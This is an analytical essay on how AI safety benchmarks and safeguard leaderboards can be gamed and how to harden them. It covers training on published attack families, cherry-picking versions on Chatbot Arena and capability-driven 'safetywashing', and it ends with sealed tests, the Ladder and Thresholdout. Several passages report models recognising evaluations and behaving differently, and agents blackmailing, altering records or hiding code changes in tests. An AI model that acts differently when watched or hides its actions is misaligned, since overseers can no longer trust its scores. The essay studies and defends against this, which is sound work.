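Filter B shows how a developer could game a shift metric. It catches 90% of familiar attacks and 70% of new ones, which gave it an effective robustness of +4 points on the invented baseline. If its developer weakens it so that it catches only 80% of familiar attacks but still 70% of new ones, the baseline prediction for new attacks falls from 66.5% to 53%, and B's effective robustness rises to +17 points. The gap between its two catch rates also halves, from 20 points to 10.

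The same act can fall under two of these headings. Manheim and Garrabrant use "causal" when the person who relies on the metric makes the change, as when a developer tracks its own progress on a family and then trains on it. If the developer trains on the family to climb someone else's leaderboard, that would be a cobra effect, one of their adversarial cases. The name comes from a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones.

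### Selecting the luckiest entrant

Regressional effects can occur without bad intent. Suppose a leaderboard ranks ten filters whose true robustness has a standard deviation of 5 points. The test adds noise with the same standard deviation, which is about the sampling error for a filter that catches 80% of 64 attacks. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(5² + 5²), or 7.1 points.

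The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the leader appears to be 10.9 points above average. Noise accounts for half the variance in the scores, and therefore on average for half the leader's margin, which leaves a true margin of about 5.4 points. The filter that is truly best would be about 7.7 points above average, so the leaderboard often puts the wrong filter first.

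| Entrants | Noise (standard deviation) | Leader's apparent margin | Leader's true margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 points | 10.9 points | 5.4 points |
| 100 | 5 points | 17.7 points | 8.9 points |
| 10 | 1 point | 7.8 points | 7.5 points |
| 100 | 1 point | 12.8 points | 12.3 points |

With more entrants, the leader is better, but its score overstates its margin more. Reducing the noise to 1 point nearly removes this overstatement, but at an 80% detection rate that requires testing 1,600 attacks instead of 64.

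The problem is worse when one developer tests many versions of a filter and publishes only the best score. If the versions are equally robust and their noise is independent, the best of ten appears 7.7 points better than it is on average, and the best of 27 about 10 points better. Versions tested on the same prompts have partly correlated noise, which makes this inflation smaller. The Ladder algorithm is meant to limit the inflation by reporting a new score only when it clearly beats the developer's previous best.

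In all these examples, choosing the top filter is still better than choosing at random. Whether that remains true depends on the errors, meaning the differences between metric and goal, according to El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the metric further doesn't help the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the form depends on the tail of the error distribution, and that long tails favour Goodhart's law.

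A rare but very large error could make a safety leaderboard's ranking meaningless. Suppose one filter in fifty has memorised the published test and scores 99% on it, but performs badly on everything else. A leaderboard with ten filters has an 18% chance of including at least one like this, and a leaderboard with a hundred has an 87% chance. Adding filters therefore makes it more likely that one of the worst ranks first.

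### Training on the weakest published family

Filter A catches only 25% of the attacks in Family 4, so the obvious way to improve its scores is to train it on that family. Suppose its developer does this until it catches 85%, nothing else changes, and a fifth family of attacks appears after the leaderboard has published its results.

| Score | A before | A after |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar data | 98% | 98% |
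| Families 1, 2 and 3 | 90%, 85%, 80% | 90%, 85%, 80% |
| Family 4 | 25% | 85% |
| Mean of the four published families | 70% | 85% |
| Worst published family | 25% | 80% |
| Gap | 28 points | 13 points |
| Family 5, not yet published | 30% | 30% |

A now beats B on the mean, the worst family and the gap. Its users benefit because it stops most of the Family 4 attacks it used to miss. But a buyer who takes the worst score of 80% as a floor for future attacks will badly overestimate A's score on Family 5.

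Because A was trained on family 4, that family is no longer held out, and an operator who knew about the extra training could remove it from A's average. The average of the other three families is also 85%, so removing family 4 would hide A's old weakness as well as training on it did. Only a test on a new family would show that A still generalises badly.

### What the Kaggle competitions showed

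*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019), the largest study of damage from repeated testing in practice, found very little. It examined 120 competitions on Kaggle, a website where participants compete to make the best predictions on a dataset. Kaggle divides each test set into a public and a private part. Participants receive all the test examples without labels and usually cannot tell which part an example belongs to. They see their public scores throughout the competition, but the final ranking uses the private scores, which Kaggle reveals at the end.

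If participants had tuned their models to the public part, their public scores should have been higher than their private ones. In the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average difference was mostly within two points and was negative about as often as positive. Even in a competition with 35,247 submissions, public and private accuracy matched closely. Among the top tenth of submissions, where tuning should matter most, the differences in the four most popular competitions were about one point or less.

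Five of the 34 competitions had larger differences, and Roelofs and colleagues attribute these to flaws in the tests. One did not split its data at random, and three had a public or private part with only 90 to 209 examples. The fifth had about 4,000 examples, but they were brain recordings from just seven people. Results were similar in the 86 competitions that used other metrics, such as AUC.

The study did find signs of mild overfitting. In many cases, especially among the top submissions, public and private scores differed by more than chance would explain, but with very large test sets even a tiny difference is statistically significant. The results agree with those of Recht and colleagues, whose rebuilt image tests hardly changed the ranking of models. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) likewise found that automated searches for training settings caused no overfitting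 in about 60% of runs.

### Why safeguards may be less protected

The Kaggle study compared scores on two parts of a random split. Both parts contain the same kinds of example, so the comparison can only detect overfitting to individual examples, which is less than a safety leaderboard needs to detect. If an operator split Family 4's prompts at random after A's extra training, A would catch about 85% of the attacks in each half. The comparison would show no overfitting, although A still catches only 30% of Family 5. Roelofs and colleagues deliberately left distribution shift out of their study, and suggest that it may be a more pressing problem than reusing test sets.

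Safety test sets are also smaller. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least 10,000 examples to protect against this kind of overfitting, whereas BELLS-O has 100 requests for each kind of harm. At a detection rate of 80%, the standard error is 0.4 points with 10,000 attacks and 4 points with 100, so chance can raise the score of one version of a filter ten times as much on the smaller test. A large set of prompts offers less protection than it seems to if only a handful of people wrote them, as with the brain recordings from seven people.

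*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) reviews theoretical work showing that reusing a test set causes less bias when a task has many classes. ImageNet has a thousand classes, but a filter usually has only two, harmful and harmless.

Kaggle participants also have a reason to avoid overfitting, because the private scores decide who wins. A leaderboard that uses only published prompts gives developers no such reason, and its prompts usually come with their labels. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) describes tuning on test data as common practice and notes that earlier studies had not isolated its effect when developers tune all the compared models this way.

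Published prompts can also end up in a model's training data, which researchers call contamination. This can happen by accident, because developers collect much of that data from the web. Contamination is one possible reason for Qwen3Guard-8B's poor results on newly written prompts.

### Private versions on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena shows what can happen when commercial developers care about a ranking. Visitors enter a prompt and vote for the better of two unnamed models' replies, and the site turns the votes into ratings. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined data on two million of these comparisons. They found that the Arena let a few companies test several versions of a model in private and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10 between January and March 2025. The researchers found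 none from academic laboratories in that period.

To measure the benefit, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. The copies were rated 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the difference could be due to chance, but a developer who could discard the lower score would still gain four places. Singh and colleagues also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which were rated 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

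These experiments are better evidence than the paper's simulation, whose reported results conflict. The paper reports a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions in one passage, but about 50 points from testing twenty in another. Several of the researchers also work for Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena. Their experiments with real submissions don't depend on that interest, but those experiments cover only two pairs of models.

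Repeated prompts make the Arena easier to train for, even though new ones arrive every day. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025, and the figure rises to 9% with close paraphrases. Companies with more models on the site also see more of the prompts. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with public weights together received 29.7%. A safety leaderboard that replaces its prompts every month could have the same weakness if the new attacks resemble the old ones and only some developers can see them.

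### Training for the task without seeing the test

A developer can raise a score without access to the test items. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) define "training on the test task" as any use of knowledge about a test in training, such as training on questions in the same format. They consider this acceptable or at least unavoidable, unlike training on the test items themselves.

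Researchers compared 56 language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Among models trained with the same amount of computing, those from after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older ones. They then gave every model the same extra training on similar questions, and both differences shrank to 0.5 points.

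Next, they checked whether practice alone could produce such a lead. They took only older models and gave half of them the extra training. That half moved ahead by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. The lead disappeared when both halves got more training of the same kind.

The newer models' advantage seems to depend more on question format than on memorised questions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found no such advantage on two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, when they scored models by which answer each gave the highest probability. The advantage appeared when they rewrote the same questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format. Memorising the questions would have helped in both formats.

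Keeping a safety leaderboard's test prompts secret is not enough if developers know what kind of prompts to expect. A developer could generate thousands of role-play jailbreaks in the leaderboard's style, train on them, and do well on the secret ones. Giving every entrant the same extra training would be a poor remedy, because the choice of training attacks is a large part of what distinguishes one filter from another. It would also require access to the weights of commercial products.

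### When the gain carries over

Training aimed at a test can produce a narrow gain or a broad one. Singh and colleagues give an example of a narrow gain. They gave three copies of a language model the same amount of training but different shares of Arena data, then measured how often each copy beat another model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on difficult Arena prompts.

| Share of training data from the Arena | Win rate on Arena prompts | MMLU |
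|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while the MMLU score fell slightly, so the higher win rate was not part of a general improvement. The comparison doesn't show how the three copies would do with chatbot users elsewhere, because MMLU measures knowledge, which practice at chatting is unlikely to improve. Akhi's prompt-injection filter is a closer example for safeguards. It got better at catching encoded attacks but worse at passing harmless encoded requests.

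Anthropic reports a gain that carried over much better. Its tests of "agentic misalignment" present an ethical dilemma to a model working on its own with software tools, which may respond by, for example, resorting to blackmail. Training on a small set of ordinary chats where the model advises a user on an ethical dilemma reduced the rate of misaligned behaviour to zero. The chats involved no tools, so the model could not have succeeded by learning the test's format. According to The Jerusalem Post, Claude models since Haiku 4.5 have scored perfectly on these tests.

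The chats and the tests shared a subject but not a format, whereas Akhi's examples taught the filter to treat a format as a sign of attack. That may explain the different outcomes, but two cases are too few to establish a rule. Anthropic also chose its example from techniques that had worked surprisingly well, so other training data of this kind may generalise less.

A later post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes a broad search for failures in new simulated workplaces, which found agents altering records, hiding a code change, mislabelling a transcript and coaching a person who was acting for them. These failures, which are the equivalent of Family 5, are compatible with real progress on blackmail, but a perfect score on the original tests would not have revealed them.

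### Safety scores that follow general capability

A developer can also raise a safety score by building on a more capable model. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how closely safety benchmarks track general ability. The title is their term for presenting gains in capability as gains in safety. Their method has three steps:

1. Test a set of models on general benchmarks, such as mathematics and reasoning, and put the standardised scores in a matrix A with one row per model.
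2. Calculate the rank correlations between the benchmarks, and find the set of weights v that captures the most variation. The product Av gives each model a single capability score.
3. Calculate the rank correlation between the models' capability scores and their scores on a safety benchmark.

The capability score accounted for 71% of the variation among the 22 chat models and 72% among the 24 base models, which had no chat training. In the next table, a positive correlation means more capable models do better on safety.

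| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Models | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ, disambiguated questions | Social bias, when the text settles the answer | Base | 0.90 |
| ETHICS | Moral judgements | Chat | 0.80 |
| AdvGLUE | Language tasks with altered inputs | Chat | 0.68 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Social bias, when the text leaves the answer open | Chat | 0.29 |
| HarmBench, direct requests | Resistance to harmful requests | Chat | 0.08 |
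| WMDP | Hazardous knowledge, which counts against a model | Chat | −0.86 |

Ren and colleagues found that about half of the safety benchmarks they studied were highly correlated with capability, according to a summary in AI Safety Newsletter's *California AI Legislation*. The newsletter comes from the Center for AI Safety, where several of the researchers worked. The researchers also found that robustness tests with fixed prompts tended to correlate more strongly with capability than tests whose attacks respond to the model. A held-out-family score on fixed prompts might therefore rise mostly because developers have moved to better base models.

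A score that correlates with capability can still be right, because users are safer if a filter built on a larger model catches more new attacks. But the correlation matters to an evaluator who wants to know whether a developer's safety methods have improved. That evaluator would have to compare filters built on the same base model, or on models of similar ability.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models. In one of them, R-Judge, a model judges whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. Models' accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe records had a rank correlation of 0.71 with their MMLU scores, but their accuracy on safe records alone had a correlation of only 0.16. Whether a benchmark appears to measure capability can therefore depend on which of its metrics the evaluator uses.

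It can also depend on having enough models. The correlation of 0.16 had been 0.85 among the first nine models tested. A trade-off between R-Judge and another benchmark, AgentHarm, also disappeared as the study grew, with the correlation moving from −0.64 with 7 models to 0.02 with 18. When Wang, Han and colleagues drew random sets of seven models from the eighteen, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Small leaderboards are likely to show similar chance correlations.

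R-Judge's headline metric is F1. A model that always answers "unsafe" has an F1 of 2π / (1 + π), where π is the share of unsafe records. That share is 52.7%, so such a model scores 0.690, higher than five of the 21 real models. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent can score well by being incompetent. Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models that completed the three main benchmarks, although it judged only 4% of R-Judge's safe records correctly.

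The benchmarks also disagree enough to give developers a choice. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. Benchmarks meant to test the same safety concept often ranked the models very differently. Accuracy on BBQ, a bias benchmark, correlated more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ is often the only bias result in recent commercial model releases. A developer who can choose which safety benchmark to advertise has the same advantage as one who can choose among noisy scores.

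### Models that recognise tests

A score can lose its meaning even if the developer doesn't try to game it, because some language models can distinguish tests from ordinary use. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. It matters most for safeguards that train the model itself to refuse. A small filter is unlikely to reason about its situation, although it can learn a benchmark's style as a shortcut.

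A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual because its answers are likely to be checked, or worse because actions in a simulation have no consequences (*EvalDetectBench*, 2026). The resulting error can therefore go in either direction. Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests when it recognises a test and 70% otherwise. If it recognises one test in eight, its measured refusal rate is 73%. If a later version recognises 45.5% of tests, the measured rate rises to 81%, although its behaviour with users has not changed.

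Those two recognition rates come from *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), which reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked two Claude models after each interaction whether it had been a test. Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests, and its successor, Opus 4.6, identified 45.5%. Yet the share of interactions in which the model mentioned a test without being asked fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. The institute's *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) treats prompted and unprompted awareness as separate measures.

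Developers who count only unprompted remarks can miss a model's awareness that it is being tested. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the Beam model mentions being tested in safety evaluations and in real traffic. The rates were similar except in the jailbreak tests, where some remarks about a user's jailbreak attempt may count as awareness. This comparison is useful for catching tests that look obviously artificial. But the figures for Opus 4.6 show that a model can mention tests less often while becoming better at recognising them, so similar rates are weak evidence that Beam treats tests and real requests alike.

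Models also encode information about tests that may never appear in their outputs. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained linear probes on the internal activations of six models. At the best layer, every probe separated test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUC above 0.7. The probes may partly respond to differences in style between the two sets of prompts, and their success doesn't show that this information affects the models' behavior.

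*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a model that researchers trained to write code differently during tests. When they altered its activations to make it treat a test as ordinary use, it showed less of the test behaviour. This shows that researchers can detect and reduce such an effect, but not how common it is in commercial models, because they built the behaviour in. The paper also cites work suggesting that what models learn about evaluations in training can make them behave more safely, even when they never mention a test. Published descriptions of a benchmark could therefore affect its scores even if none of its prompts appear in the training data.

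Keeping prompts secret does not solve this problem, because a model can recognise a test it has never seen. Making the prompts more realistic should help, but the AISI case study points out that some tasks will look suspicious however well testers write them, because nobody yet uses models for work with such high stakes. It adds that this does little harm if real users set the same tasks, since the model would be just as suspicious of those. The problem is worst for rare and dangerous requests, which a safety leaderboard most needs to include. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes an outside evaluator that declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

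## Reporting rules that make the metrics harder to game

An operator can make the easy ways of raising a headline metric less rewarding, though no rule can stop developers from targeting it. Five rules help: sealed tests, new attack families for each round, limits on submissions, registration of every version a developer tests, and independent evaluators. Each has drawbacks, and some tactics still work when all five are in place.

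### Sealed tests and AILuminate's two prompt sets

A sealed test uses data that the operator keeps secret from the developers whose systems it scores, so they can't train on the test items. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues illustrate the danger of such training with GPT-4, which solved ten out of ten older problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, but none of ten recent ones. The recent problems may have been harder, but that alone is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

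AILuminate, the MLCommons benchmark for chat systems, has a secret official set of prompts and a separate practice set. Three suppliers wrote the 24,000 English prompts, which cover 12 hazards, and MLCommons randomly assigned 12,000 to each set (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025, *AILuminate*). Anyone can download a tenth of the practice set, and developers can ask for the rest. Only scores on the official set count.

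MLCommons also keeps secret its evaluator, a group of language models that judge whether a response is hazardous. A developer with a copy could use it to block every response it would judge hazardous. The developer's system would then score perfectly while still giving any hazardous responses that the evaluator misses.

MLCommons also prohibits developers from tuning a system to refuse questions selectively on the benchmark's hazard topics, and from advertising a score for a system whose weights, system prompt or safety features differ from those of the tested version. It can permanently ban a system for a violation.

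One weakness of this design as a test of distribution shift is that the official and practice prompts come from the same pool, so they share suppliers, hazards and styles. A developer who trains on the practice set is therefore training on the same families that appear in the official test. Comparing scores on the two sets can reveal memorised prompts, but not failure on new kinds of attack. Ghosh and colleagues report that the licence prohibits training on the sample prompts. However, they also name a CC-BY licence for the public ones, which generally allows any use with attribution, and MLCommons now describes all 12,000 practice prompts as public. An official set that included whole families missing from the practice set would test generalisation better.

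### New families for each round

An operator can write several new families for each round, keep them secret until every entrant has a score, and then publish them for practice. Developers can then train on last round's families without distorting the next ranking, and outsiders can read the prompts. If the next round used Family 5, for example, Filter A's extra training on the published Family 4 would no longer hide its weakness.

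Writing new prompts is expensive. MLCommons' *Continuous Prompt Stewardship* (2026) lists what this work requires for AILuminate, including reserve prompts, a supply of qualified writers and human reviewers for difficult cases. Few benchmark developers make this effort. On BenchRisk, a framework for assessing benchmarks, the median longevity score across 26 benchmarks was 5 out of 100. AILuminate scored 75, though MLCommons is reporting on its own product.

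MLCommons plans to replace prompts when measurements show they have gone stale, for example because they no longer separate stronger systems from weaker ones. This uses writers' time well, but a fixed schedule is safer for families that are supposed to be new, because a family stops being new as soon as developers can train on it.

New prompts can also reveal that old ones have leaked. Suppose a filter catches 90% of 400 old attacks and 80% of 400 new ones written to the same specification. The 10-point drop is four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. If other filters drop by about as much, the new prompts are probably just harder. If they don't, the filter's developer has probably trained on the old ones. AILuminate uses this kind of comparison, but Ghosh and colleagues say it had not adopted another protection, which is to search the web for leaked prompts.

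Changing the families makes scores from different rounds hard to compare. Operators can reduce this problem by rerunning a few old filters in each round, which shows whether the new families are harder.

### Submission limits and the Ladder algorithm

Even when a test is secret, each score reveals some information about it. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) demonstrates this with an attack on Kaggle's public leaderboard, where participants submit a list of labels for the test items. The attacker submits many random lists, keeps those that get at least half the labels right, and combines them by majority vote. Each kept list does slightly better than chance on the leaderboard's items, so the combined list scores well above 50% there, although it is no better than guessing on other items. With k submissions and n test items, the gap between the leaderboard score and true accuracy can grow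 in proportion to √(k/n).

A developer who submits a filter and can't see the prompts can't carry out exactly this attack, but can still keep whichever changes happen to raise the score. The simplest defence is to limit submissions. By the formula, reducing submissions from 100 to 4 cuts the possible error to a fifth. However, a developer who fixes a real weakness may have to wait for the next round to prove it.

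AILuminate doesn't allow evaluation on demand, but it had not set a strict limit on the number of evaluations. MLCommons' *Technical Users* describes an online practice test that uses the secret evaluator and about half of the full prompt set. The practice test's results are close to the official ones, so developers can tune a system against it before the official test.

The Ladder algorithm limits how much developers learn from each score, without limiting how often they submit. It uses a loss, such as the share of test items a filter gets wrong, and a step size η:

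1. Set the best loss so far to infinity, so that the first submission always gets a score.
2. Calculate the new submission's loss on the secret items.
3. If this loss is more than η below the best loss, round it to the nearest multiple of η, publish it and make it the new best loss.
4. Otherwise, publish the old best loss again.

Suppose η is 2 points and the best loss so far is 20%. If a new version has a loss of 19%, developers see 20%. If it has a loss of 16.3%, they see 16%. Developers therefore learn nothing from small differences, which are often noise.

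Blum and Hardt define the leaderboard's error as the largest difference, at any point, between the published loss and the true loss of the best submission so far. If the test items are independent draws from one distribution and η is well chosen, this error is, with high probability, at most a constant times

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

The number of submissions, k, appears only inside a logarithm, so even a large k adds little to the bound. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can guarantee an error below a constant times √(log(k) / n).

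The Ladder's guarantee is weak for a typical safety test. With 10 submissions, 400 items and the best choice of η, Blum and Hardt's full formula allows an error of about 40 points at 95% confidence, or about 14 points with 10,000 items. These figures assume the worst possible developer, and the Ladder did much better in experiments. When Blum and Hardt simulated their attack on 4,000 labels, Kaggle's method gave a strongly inflated score, while the Ladder's error stayed within the range expected by chance. The Ladder also ranked 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition nearly the same way Kaggle did.

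Both experiments used a version that sets its own step size. It publishes a new score only if the improvement is larger than one standard error of the difference between the two submissions. For two versions of a filter that disagree on 10% of 400 items, the threshold is about 1.6 points.

Developers can get around a submission limit by opening several accounts, which also weakens the Ladder. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of test data the Ladder needs to keep the error within a given limit grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so ten accounts require about ten times as much data as one.

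### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, propose a way to use the same secret data, called the holdout, for a very large number of questions. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, also needs a training set that the developer can see. For each question, such as how accurate a filter is, the algorithm follows these steps:

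1. Calculate the answer on the training set and on the holdout.
2. If the two answers differ by less than a slightly randomised threshold, return the training answer.
3. Otherwise, return the holdout answer with some random noise added, and subtract one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, stop answering.

Developers thus learn very little about the holdout unless their filter has overfitted to the training data. Dwork and colleagues tested the algorithm, Thresholdout, on random labels, which no classifier can predict with more than 50% accuracy. When an analyst used an ordinary holdout both to choose 500 of 10,000 features and to test the resulting classifier, the reported accuracy was over 63%. Thresholdout prevented this overfitting, but the accuracies it reported could be off by up to 4 points.

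This method would suit AILuminate's two sets, with the practice set as training data and the official set as the holdout. It would not suit a test on new attack families. Filter A catches 98% of familiar attacks and 70% of new ones, so its scores on the training data and the holdout would differ by more than the threshold every time, and its developer would soon use up the budget without overfitting to any test item.

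Neither the Ladder nor Thresholdout can prevent failures under distribution shift, because their guarantees apply only to new items from the same distribution as the test. They also can't stop a developer from training on leaked prompts or on a published family.

### Registering every version

A developer who tests ten versions and publishes only the best score can gain several points by luck, a problem that *The Leaderboard Illusion* documented on Chatbot Arena. Under a registration rule, the developer lists all the versions before seeing any scores, and the operator publishes every result. Readers can then adjust for the number of attempts, which Dwork and colleagues note is easy when the full list of attempts is known and doesn't depend on the test data.

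For ten registered filters and 400 items, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, puts all ten scores within 8.7 points of their true values at 95% confidence. This bound is far tighter than the Ladder's 40 points because the developer can't use one score to design the next version.

The correction to a single score is small. Suppose a filter catches 248 of 400 attacks, or 62%. The lower bound of the 95% Wilson interval is 57.2%. If this filter was the best of ten registered versions, dividing the permitted error rate by ten lowers that bound to 55.0%.

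Registration lets competitors see each other's failed attempts, which may discourage some developers from entering. The rule also can't cover versions that developers test privately on similar attacks or submit under another company's name.

MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* instead prohibit publishing any results other than official ones. This stops a developer from advertising a lucky practice score, but as worded, the rule would also apply to an outside researcher who found a problem.

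### Independent evaluators

All of these rules depend on the operator applying them fairly. NIST, the US standards agency, bars participants in its generative AI challenges from examining the test data and from using NIST's name in advertising. Truong and colleagues report that in NIST's face recognition tests, vendors never see the test images and the agency publishes detailed results.

Evaluators who depend on the companies they score have a conflict of interest. MLCommons is a nonprofit, but its board includes companies, and employees of Google, Meta and NVIDIA helped write its AILuminate benchmark. Companies that sponsored the benchmark could choose to have their systems included in the first results. These ties are a good reason for an outside audit, though they don't show that the scores are biased.

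Even an independent evaluator usually has to send its prompts to a commercial system's provider, which could record them. For AILuminate, MLCommons makes agreements with providers so that their abuse detection doesn't block the thousands of harmful prompts it sends. Those agreements could also help a provider identify the test traffic.

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a pilot that addresses the risk of recording. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes running a Gemini Flash Lite model in a protected computing environment, with MLCommons and three other organisations as partners. The evaluators can't see the model's weights, and Google can't see the prompts. The environment is part of Google's own cloud service, so sceptics may want someone else to inspect it. The method doesn't stop a model from recognising that it is being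 tested.

### When gaming costs more than improvement

Rules against gaming matter less if real improvement is the easiest way to get a good score. In a 1991 paper, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied a worker who divides effort among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If the tasks compete for the worker's time, paying more for measured results draws effort away from the unmeasured tasks. When those are important enough, a fixed wage can work better than a bonus. Similarly, a leaderboard that rewards detection on four published families draws effort away from preparing for future attacks.

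*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) shows when a scoring rule can avoid this problem. In its main example, a teacher grades students on a test and homework. Studying raises both marks, cheating raises only the test mark, and copying answers raises only the homework mark.

Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to each of a student's two marks, while an hour of cheating or copying adds 3 points to only one. If the marks count equally, studying adds 2 points an hour to the final grade and cheating adds 1.5, so studying is better. If the test counts for 90%, cheating on it adds 2.7 points an hour while studying still adds 2, so the student will cheat.

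Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that the teacher can choose weights that make studying worthwhile unless students can replace an hour of studying with less than an hour of cheating and copying combined, without lowering either mark. In this example, the replacement takes two-thirds of an hour of each, or 1⅓ hours in total, so such weights exist.

The same reasoning applies to attack families. Suppose a week of broad work, such as collecting more varied training data, raises a filter's detection rate by b points on every family. A week of narrow training raises it by a points on one family only. Matching a week of broad work on m families then takes

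m × b / a weeks of narrow training

With a = 20 and b = 4, narrow training on four published families takes 0.8 weeks, so a developer who wants a high score will choose it. If the operator instead draws the four families at random from 40 possible types of attack after submissions close, the developer has to prepare for all 40. That would take eight weeks of narrow training, so broad robustness becomes the fastest way to score well.

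This works only if developers know how to improve broad robustness. The best of Fomin's seven remedies raised held-out accuracy by 0.7 points. If a week of broad work added only 0.4 points per family, narrow training would again take 0.8 weeks, even with 40 families. The families also have to be hard to predict. If the operator keeps reusing templates, developers need to prepare for far fewer than 40.

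Kleinberg and Raghavan don't consider a secret scoring rule a robust solution, because the results leak information that gives insiders an advantage. Drawing the attack types at random avoids much of this problem, since the operator can publish the rule and the possible types without knowing which ones will come up. Truong and colleagues cite a related result by Ederer and colleagues, that people spread their effort across tasks if they know the evaluator will choose at random between two sets of weights. This can work better than any transparent scheme when people dislike risk and know more than the evaluator about their own strengths. A large company that can withstand one bad round may not dislike risk enough for the result to apply.

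*Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends this research to people who may not fully understand the scoring rule. Developers facing a sealed test are often in that position.

### Objections to secret tests

Published hashes partly address the objection that outsiders can't check a secret test. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it is practically impossible to find a different file with the same code. If the operator publishes the hash before the round and the test file afterwards, anyone can confirm that the prompts and labels didn't change once the scores were in. Goel and colleagues recommend that the records for auditors include a log, with hashes, of prompts, responses, timestamps and model versions.

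A matching hash doesn't show that the labels are right, but an auditor can check them by reading a random sample before the round. If a sample of 60 prompts has no wrong labels, the auditor can be 95% confident that no more than about 5% of all labels are wrong. Truong and colleagues also recommend keeping the questions private but publishing the test's design, including what it is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. The SAT, a US college entrance exam, works roughly this way.

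Releasing the prompts after the round lets everyone check them, but too late for a buyer who has already relied on the scores. It also gives attackers working prompts, so the operator may have to withhold the most dangerous ones permanently.

Secret prompts can also leak. If each family counts in only one round, a leak afterwards does little harm, since the operator was going to publish the prompts anyway. A leak before the round could still decide the ranking. Running the test in a protected environment reduces that risk, but an employee of the operator could still pass on the prompts.

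Narrow coverage is harder to fix. A few attack families are a small sample of what attackers might try, and fixed prompts leave out attackers who adapt. Ghosh and colleagues describe a preliminary study for AILuminate in which the company PRISM Eval rewrote attack prompts in response to a system's answers. The prompts' success rate rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. Operators should therefore run adaptive attacks as a separate test and publish the results beside the sealed score.

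### A specimen report

For the three invented filters, suppose the operator announces these rules before the round:

- A filter may flag at most 1% of harmless prompts.
- It must catch at least 85% of familiar attacks.
- Filters that meet both conditions rank by the lower confidence bound on their worst unseen family.
- The report shows the gap between familiar and new data but does not use it for ranking.

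Each family contains 400 attacks. The lower confidence bound is the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n − z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the detection rate, n is 400 and z is 1.96. All three filters do worst on Family 4.

| Rank | Filter | Harmless prompts flagged | Familiar data | Mean of unseen families | Worst unseen family | Lower bound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
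| 1 | B | 1% | 90% | 70% | 62% | 57.2% | 20 points |
| 2 | A | 1% | 98% | 70% | 25% | 21.0% | 28 points |
| Not ranked | C | 1% | 60% | 57% | 54% | 49.1% | 3 points |

B ranks first, and C gets no credit for its small gap. The floor also discourages weakening B on familiar attacks to improve its gap and effective robustness, because B would drop out of the ranking at 80% on familiar data. A's developer could train on Family 4 after its release, but if the next round included Family 5, A's lower bound would be at most 26%.

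The operator calculates a bound for each family and reports the lowest. The reported bound needs no extra correction for the number of families, even though the minimum of several noisy scores tends to be too low. It can exceed the true worst rate only if the bound for the truly worst family is too high, which happens about 2.5% of the time. The reported bound covers only the families in the test, so B could still do worse on a fifth family.

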